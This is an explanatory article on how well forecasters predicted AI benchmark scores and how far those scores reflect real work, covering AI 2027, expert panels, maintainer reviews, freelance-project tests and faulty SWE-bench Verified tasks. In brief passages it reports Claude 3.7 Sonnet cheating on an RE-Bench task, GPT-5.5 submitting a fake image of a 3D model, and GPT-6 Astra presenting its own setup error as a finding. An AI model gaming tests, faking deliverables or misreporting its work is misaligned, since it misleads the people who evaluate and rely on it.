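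Accuracy on these questions had little to do with timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate, and the difference in accuracy was well within chance. The AI Futures Project remarks that one might naively conclude that 2030 is on track, since the median respondent expected human-level AI that year and was about right on benchmarks, but the same reasoning would also support the later dates that other respondents gave.

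### Longer records of forecasts

The survey's respondents followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance fast. Broader panels have predicted scores less accurately, nearly always by underestimating them.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened:

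| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score achieved on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and weapons, the typical participant did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. This is weaker support for curve-fitting than it seems, because the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and AI benchmark scores are neither. Short-term accuracy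 in the tournament did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risks, much as accuracy in the AI Digest survey did not correlate with timelines.

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% predicted for 2030.

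That miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. Each extra solution adds nearly seven percentage points, so a starting score of 7% is very weak evidence of how fast a model is improving.

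LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon became outdated almost as quickly. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. According to Todd, a model reached three hours that April.

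Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has graded his own forecasts. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of every group on the panel, but he gives the top score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The institute reported 33%, and changes to the benchmark's problems may explain the difference. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his intervals and the other two were far too low.

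Besides his mistake about low scores, Todd blames his habit of choosing a number halfway between two trends. He often did this because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. AI stayed on the faster trend. His wider review found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

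As with SWE-bench Verified, whether a curve could have predicted the 94% on FrontierMath depends mostly on whether one large jump counts as part of the trend. A straight line in logits from o3's 24% in December 2024 through the 40.7% of December 2025 reaches only 55% in September 2026. If the line starts from the 2% of November 2024 instead, it includes the jump to 24% and reaches 89%.

In January 2026 Cotra instead extrapolated the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model that Epoch AI fits to its scores on many benchmarks. The best model stood at 154 and the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. That corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, which she lowered to 80% because progress usually slows near the top. Her forecast was still too low, but by far less than that of Todd, who had several months' less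 evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised set of 295 problems, so the early forecasts and the latest scores may refer to different versions, though a revision is unlikely to account for a gap of 62 points.

### Why SWE-bench Verified went the other way

Nearly all of the large underestimates were on benchmarks where AI started with a low score: 7% on MATH and on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 24.5% on OSWorld, and 35% on Cybench. AI was already scoring above 60% on SWE-bench Verified when most people made their forecasts. At that level the S-curve is already flattening, so the same improvement in a model adds fewer points.

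This can't be the whole explanation, because progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slow in logits:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast gain (logits) | Actual gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Forecasters expected about as much progress on SWE-bench Verified as on Cybench, but actual progress was half the forecast on SWE-bench Verified and twice the forecast on Cybench.

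Inaccurate starting scores explain a good part of both misses. With one attempt per task, the best SWE-bench Verified score in December 2024 was 62%, not o3's 71.7%. Adding the forecast gain of 1.06 logits to 62% gives 82.5%, less than two points above the result. On Cybench the starting score was too low, as respondents saw 35% when the best score was already 45%. Adding the forecast gain of 1.11 logits to 45% gives 71%, which removes nearly half of the 20-point miss. These calculations are only a rough guide, because not all respondents started from the same score. Epoch found that some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 55%, because the organisers took several weeks to add o3 to the survey's reference figures.

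Even from 62%, the rise to 80.9% is a gain of 0.95 logits, less than half the gain on OSWorld. Faulty tasks probably account for some of the difference. If they limit the highest achievable score to 90%, the same rise is a gain of 1.39 logits. The median forecast of 88% therefore looks especially bold. Epoch found that all the models it had tested on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single system would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach 88%.

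The argument about optimisation may also have misled people. Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements, and some employees at AI companies had the job of raising the score. Forecasters took this as a reason to expect fast progress. But the companies were already working on the score before the survey opened, so the starting score included the benefit. Computer use was at an earlier stage. Anthropic had first offered it to developers only in October 2024, so OSWorld probably had more easy gains left.

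The differences between the benchmarks also partly reflect who made the forecasts. The SWE-bench Verified forecast came from a group with short timelines, which was about right on two of the other four benchmarks. The panels with the worst underestimates had much more conservative members. If LEAP's experts had forecast SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, they might well have predicted a score below 80.9%. The five results are also not independent tests of anyone's judgment, because the same few models set most of the records in 2025.

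### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work). At least two questions avoid the problem of scores on a single benchmark nearing the maximum. They resolve on the evidence available on 31 December 2026, and prediction markets with the same wording roughly show how expectations have changed.

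In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 28% chance to 170–175, the most likely single range, and a 45% chance to scores of 175 or more. Cotra's January forecast of an ECI score of 169 was already below what they expected. If Epoch changes how it calculates the index, the person resolving the question will use the new scores and may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones. Lifland makes the final decision, as he did in 2025.

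The other question is how fast METR's time horizon is doubling, so people forecast the slope of a trend instead of its end point. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, using every model from the previous 12 months that set a record on release. One lucky measurement affects the fitted line less than it affects the latest score, but the line still depends on the starting values. One trader noted that METR's revised task set raised the figures for late 2025, which makes growth during 2026 look slower.

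In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* were split almost evenly among the ranges from under 3 months to 4.5 months. One trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the records up to Claude Opus 4.6. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the predicted time horizon. Cotra had predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 5.2 months. With a doubling time of 3.7 months, the same starting point leads to about 46 hours by the same date.

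By early March, Cotra considered her forecast of 24 hours clearly too conservative. Revenue has also grown fast. She expected the three companies to reach $110 billion a year by December, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

The uplift question will be harder to settle because the available measurements disagree widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. The update's own estimate for coding is 2 times.

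Cotra also set ten tests that had no score, ranging from playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old to planning a wedding for 100 guests. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of mid-August. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. Video and event planning were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising the wedding. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

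## From a benchmark score to a real capability

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores helps to date a milestone only if the scores are good evidence about the milestone. People who take a score near the ceiling as a sign that AI will soon do the real work rely on three premises, usually without stating them:

1. A high score shows that the AI is skilled at the benchmark's tasks.
2. The tasks resemble the work that the milestone describes.
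3. Nothing that the tasks leave out will hold the work back for long.

### Skill, resemblance and bottlenecks

An AI can sometimes score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. When the AI Futures Project used RE-Bench in its April 2025 timelines forecast, it dropped two of the seven tasks for this reason. On one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not found a prompt that made it attempt the task honestly. On the other, models could succeed by luck, which inflates the score of a system that makes many attempts and keeps the best. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, although FrontierMath consists of mathematics and OSWorld of office tasks. A general ability explains this pattern better than cheating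 and luck do, because those flaws differ from one benchmark to the next.

The objection about resemblance is more serious. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade, and real work rarely comes with a grading program. RE-Bench lets the AI check its score at any time. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the April 2025 forecast, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, and human experts 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings and seeing what helped, which they couldn't do without a score.

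Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the forecast with Lifland, had some evidence that this problem delays AI by months, not decades. He compared the messier and cleaner tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. In February 2025, the best AI success rate on messier tasks that take a human less than an hour was about 60%. AI had passed that rate on the cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. If lags like these persist, a forecaster can correct for them by adding about a year to the forecast.

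Erdil disputes the third premise most in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argues that people leave out many details of a researcher's job when they describe it as writing code and interpreting experiments, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. AI research also needs computing power and data, which extra programmers can't replace. One reply is to define the milestone narrowly, so that a superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments that humans choose. A shortage of computing power would then mainly affect how much progress follows the milestone. But Erdil's point about overlooked details still applies to the milestone itself.

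### Would maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a test of what a SWE-bench Verified score means in practice. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) and asked them to review patches as they normally would.

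The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests. METR assumed they would reject any that had failed. To check this, METR showed them 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found an acceptable patch for only one task.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. It did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

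About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after this adjustment. On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but their adjusted merge rate was about 32%. If the same proportion held for a model that scored 85%, its adjusted merge rate would be about 48%.

For a timeline, it matters more whether this gap is growing. A constant gap means that real ability follows the score after a delay, which a forecaster can allow for. A growing gap means that the score's trend is misleading. METR's main estimate is that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this depends heavily on which results are included:

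| Results included | Average gap (points) | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points a year) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted for human patches | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The gap between test scores and merge rates appears in every row, but it does not always grow. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak.

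The models' test scores on these tasks rose by about 27 points a year between mid-2024 and September 2025. At that rate, the 24-point gap amounts to roughly 11 months of progress. If merge rates really do rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, it amounts to about 16 months. Both figures are close to the lags that Jurkovic found on messy tasks.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches suggest that part of the gap is easy to close. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The merge rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

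METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks and might have recognised old human patches. If they did recognise them, the 68% and the adjusted gap are both too high. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The study covers only one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

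In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If a developer has to read, reject and rewrite half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, a high score can coexist with little or no productivity gain, which helps to explain METR's result.

### Tests closer to paid work

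SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the index in October 2025, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes it in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The index contains 240 projects, worth over $144,000 in total, that clients had paid for on the freelance site Upwork. They come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The AI receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, which human judges compare with the professional's version. The score is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

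The results changed enormously in a year:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic reported the latest figure when it released Claude Fable 5.2, and gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In the autumn of 2025, the best models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. The coding score was therefore a very poor measure of how much remote work AI could do. The low completion rate was also a poor reason to think such work was safe from automation for decades, because the odds of success on freelance projects rose about 27-fold in 13 months, far faster than the odds on SWE-bench Verified rose in 2025.

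Part of the rise came from better scaffolds. By July 2026, these included a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models. Its score of 16.1% covers only 218 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well above the 8.3% of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

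The index is expensive to run because it depends on human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges instead, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of its 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Tests that resemble real work are harder to grade cheaply, which is one reason forecasters usually rely on less realistic tests.

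Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. This does not mean that they could do 65% of the jobs, because all the outputs would have needed revision and the criteria they failed may have been the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

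A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that six newer or competing models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, still fell short of the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore failed Epoch's standard in the same month it completed 41.3% of freelance projects. A likely reason is that a freelance brief contains most of what the worker needs to know, while an employee has to pick up context and taste from colleagues.

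However, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test behind Epoch's result because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the test will show AI failing until it can do every task.

### Adding up the gaps

The April 2025 timelines forecast behind AI 2027 used a method called "benchmarks and gaps" to try to estimate how long AI would need to get from a high benchmark score to being a superhuman coder. By the forecast's definition, AI is a superhuman coder if an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

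The method has four steps:

1. Forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench. The authors counted a score of 1.5 on the remaining five tasks as saturation, which is roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 0.6 at the time.
2. List what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder, and arrange these gaps so that each requires everything before it and something more.
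3. Estimate how many months each gap would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress, and add up the months.
4. Convert the total into calendar time. AI that helps with research makes progress faster, while slower growth in computing power after 2028 holds it back. The authors also subtracted a few weeks or months because companies have better models internally than they have released.

The first step was to fit an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling of around 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch then chose a wider 80% range for when the score would reach 1.5, from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic chose August 2025 to November 2026.

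The estimates for the gaps, in months at the 2024 pace, were as follows:

| What the AI must learn to handle | Lifland's median (80% range) | Jurkovic's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
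| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the authors had not thought of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's median date for saturation was around the start of 2027. Adding 42.5 months gives the middle of 2030, but his simulation gave a median of December 2028. The simulated date is earlier because of the fourth step, where he assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and that this speed-up would build gradually before such a coder existed.

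The ranges show that a checkpoint on RE-Bench could settle very little. Raising or lowering the assumed ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by about half a year, while Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone runs from two months to 12 years. If RE-Bench had saturated exactly on schedule, he would have learned almost nothing about the size of the later gaps, unless the same factors affect both the saturation date and the gaps.

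### What critics made of it

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. Titotal first criticized the S-curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores. Without a preset ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached, so the forecast depended on the ceiling that the forecasters had chosen. They had tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference, but with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach a score of 1.5.

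Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo that estimating the ceiling from the data makes no sense here, because the fit put it at about 0.5, although known solutions score 1.0 and better ones are clearly possible. This is a good reply, and it is consistent with SWE-bench Verified, where a fitted ceiling of 71% would have been far too low.

Titotal also found that the simulation never used the S-curve and instead used saturation dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Jurkovic's most likely date was mid to late 2025, earlier than the curve's 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment but agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

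A deeper criticism was that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. The rest of the "benchmarks and gaps" model worked with time horizons, which METR had already measured, so the model could have started from the measured value. Instead, it used guesses of what the time horizon and its growth rate would be on the day RE-Bench saturated. In some simulations with Lifland's numbers, AI progress appeared to stop for two years and then resume its earlier trend. Lifland largely conceded the point. He said it might be better to drop RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon paper.

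On the gaps, titotal objected that nobody can check guesses about technology that does not exist yet, and that a complicated model with little data can easily produce whatever its authors already believe. Lifland accepted that many parameters had little empirical support, but argued that leaving out an important factor is also a guess, and that publishing the numbers lets others replace them. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Lifland first wrote that the criticism would not change the group's median forecast much, but later added that it might.

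Some of the model's errors had larger effects than most benchmark surprises could have. In May 2025, Lifland revised how the model handled diminishing returns to research, which added eight months to the median. Together with smaller changes, this moved his result to March 2030. In December 2025, the group disclosed a bug in the formula for the gradual speed-up, which had made the median about nine months too early. If AI progress was 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, it should have been 1.87 times as fast halfway, but the code produced 3.06.

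*Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises another objection, which is that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI crosses the known ones. A respondent replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from human-level AI, but admitted that people had once believed only a human-level AI could master chess. In the forecast, Lifland allowed only 5.5 of the 42.5 months for unknown gaps, which is the least convincing number in the table if the history of AI is a guide.

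FutureSearch used the same method and arrived at a median of January 2032. According to Schwarz in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters' biggest disagreement with Lifland and Jurkovic was about vague goals without tests, for which FutureSearch allowed 14 months more. AI companies train their models with feedback from people, other models or automatic tests. FutureSearch argued that if a task takes a human six months, researchers will struggle to produce or check training examples for it in much less time.

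Lifland argued in the forecast that an AI able to complete month-long projects would already have met many situations with poor feedback, and could carry over the skills it learned in them. He was not very confident. He admitted that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that it had affected real work less than he would have expected. Schwarz quoted this admission to support the longer estimate. Later results partly support both sides, since AI improved very quickly on freelance projects in 2026 but still failed Epoch's open-ended tasks.

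FutureSearch also allowed eight months more for large codebases. Lifland had treated the move to large codebases as about two further doublings on an existing trend, but FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task and might need new training methods. Its forecasters added seven months for cost and speed because they expected the price of running AI to fall about 10-fold a year instead of 50-fold. They added ten months for unknown problems, and thought the most likely was communication among many AI agents.

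### Lifland and Erdil

Lifland and FutureSearch gave the same range of dates for the saturation of RE-Bench, but their medians for the superhuman coder were three years apart, mostly because they expected different things to happen after saturation. Lifland disagrees in the same way, but more widely, with Erdil, who trusts benchmarks much less as a guide to the milestone.

In the spring of 2025, Lifland's median forecast for human-level AI was 2031. Erdil expected AI to automate all remote work in about 20 years, or around 2045, and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. The different definitions of these milestones can't account for the roughly 14-year gap, especially since Erdil thinks that automating AI research is about as hard as automating other remote work.

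Erdil argues that people who extrapolate to short timelines have not chosen a trend that leads to the milestone, the automation of remote work. No benchmark measures the ability to automate it, and nobody knows how impressive an AI has to be before it can. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, because customers pay for what AI does for them. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling of revenue. Under that assumption, revenue would take roughly two decades to reach $20 trillion.

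They also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. Lifland's model relies on this, while Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast within a decade without much more computing power. But this can't fully explain their disagreement, because when titotal removed the speed-ups from Lifland's original simulation, the median came out four years later, at about the end of 2032. To reach the 2040s, one also has to believe that the gaps between benchmarks and real work are much larger than Lifland thought.

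Revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil's reasoning would suggest. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold during 2025. By July 2026, by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had more than three times the three companies' total at the end of 2025. Growth therefore sped up, whereas a 30% slowdown per doubling would have more than halved the growth rate. The comparison is indirect, because Erdil extrapolated NVIDIA's revenue, and it doesn't refute a slowdown in later years. The $100 billion that Todd counted is only 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. If Erdil's slowdown began now, from a pace of three doublings a year, AI companies would still not reach that threshold until the late 2030s.

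A coding checkpoint could do little to settle this dispute. If models had reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified in the summer of 2025, Lifland would have had some reason to expect superhuman coders sooner. Erdil could have accepted the score without changing his forecast date, because he had never claimed that AI would be slow to master such tasks. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is harder for him to dismiss, because its projects are remote work that someone paid for.

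## Saturation and faulty tasks

A forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified can only come true if that score is possible. OpenAI's later count of faulty tasks suggests that 85% was slightly too high for any system that had not seen the answers. A forecaster therefore needs to know the benchmark's ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect solver could get if it knew the issue and the code but not the hidden tests or the human fix. Without faulty tasks, the ceiling would be 100%.

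### Why a score stops rising

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer separate better systems from worse. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. They call it stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling.

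The standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so two scores near 80% have to differ by about 5 points to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. The 3.7 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified are not enough. (The formula treats the scores as independent. Both models attempt the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could detect a smaller difference.)

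Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, especially older ones, and that keeping the test data private made little difference. Their figure depends on a generous margin of error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of tasks with its square root, so a 500-task benchmark is treated as if it had 22. Two scores near 80% could differ by 23 points and still count as similar. Their index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one where progress has stalled.

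Forecasters need to make that distinction, because a score can stop rising for three quite different reasons:

- AI models have stopped improving in general.
- The remaining tasks are fair but too hard for current models.
- The remaining tasks are broken, so correct solutions fail.

A general stall in AI progress would be a reason to expect the milestone later, but broken tasks are not evidence about the milestone either way. Other benchmarks can help rule out a stall. SWE-bench Verified's top score rose slowly in the second half of 2025, but scores on OSWorld and Cybench rose a lot that year, so the models had not stalled. Someone has to read the tasks to tell the hard ones from the broken ones.

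### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI did this in February 2026 for the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow. They required details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones.
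- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the type hints in the code. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function, but its name isn't in the task description. A model that fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name fails with an import error.

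A SymPy task shows how wide tests can reject a correct fix. A user reported that the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, missed the solution x = 0. The human programmer fixed this together with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the AI sees only the report about the missing solution. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

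If nobody can solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. AI 2027's target of 85% requires solving 425 tasks, seven more than that.

This ceiling is approximate. It is too low if a model can guess what the tests require, which may be possible for some faulty tasks, since OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". It may also be too high, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have unfair tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

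Faulty tasks can't explain all of AI 2027's miss. In August 2025 the best model scored 74.5%, or about 373 tasks, so it was still failing at least 45 fair ones. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 was only about 14 tasks below the estimated ceiling. Progress after then would have been hard to see on this benchmark even if the models had improved enormously.

### Why estimates of the ceiling differ

Epoch AI's much lower estimate, 5–10%, comes from the analysis that Brand and Denain published in June 2025. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. They got 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

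The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty are 16.4% of the benchmark, compared with Brand and Denain's 6%. OpenAI examined 1.6 times as many tasks as Brand and Denain had found unsolved, and its fault rate was 1.7 times as high, which together account for the gap. The higher rate is surprising because o3 sometimes solved tasks in OpenAI's set, which should make faults less common there. Brand and Denain also judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound, so looser standards don't explain their lower rate. They even rejected a task because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI searched harder. At least six engineers reviewed each task, so someone was more likely to notice that a valid solution would fail.

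Epoch also reports that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. This figure doesn't estimate the ceiling, because it includes tasks that some model solved by a lucky guess or from memory and leaves out fair tasks that no model could solve yet. But it shows that models can solve some faulty tasks, since about 63 of the 484 tasks Epoch ran were unsolved, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still cites the 5–10% estimate.

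A later paper, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), used AI to audit all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The audit counted a task as faulty only if both models judged it faulty. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. On average, 31% of the top 30 leaderboard entries solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged task.

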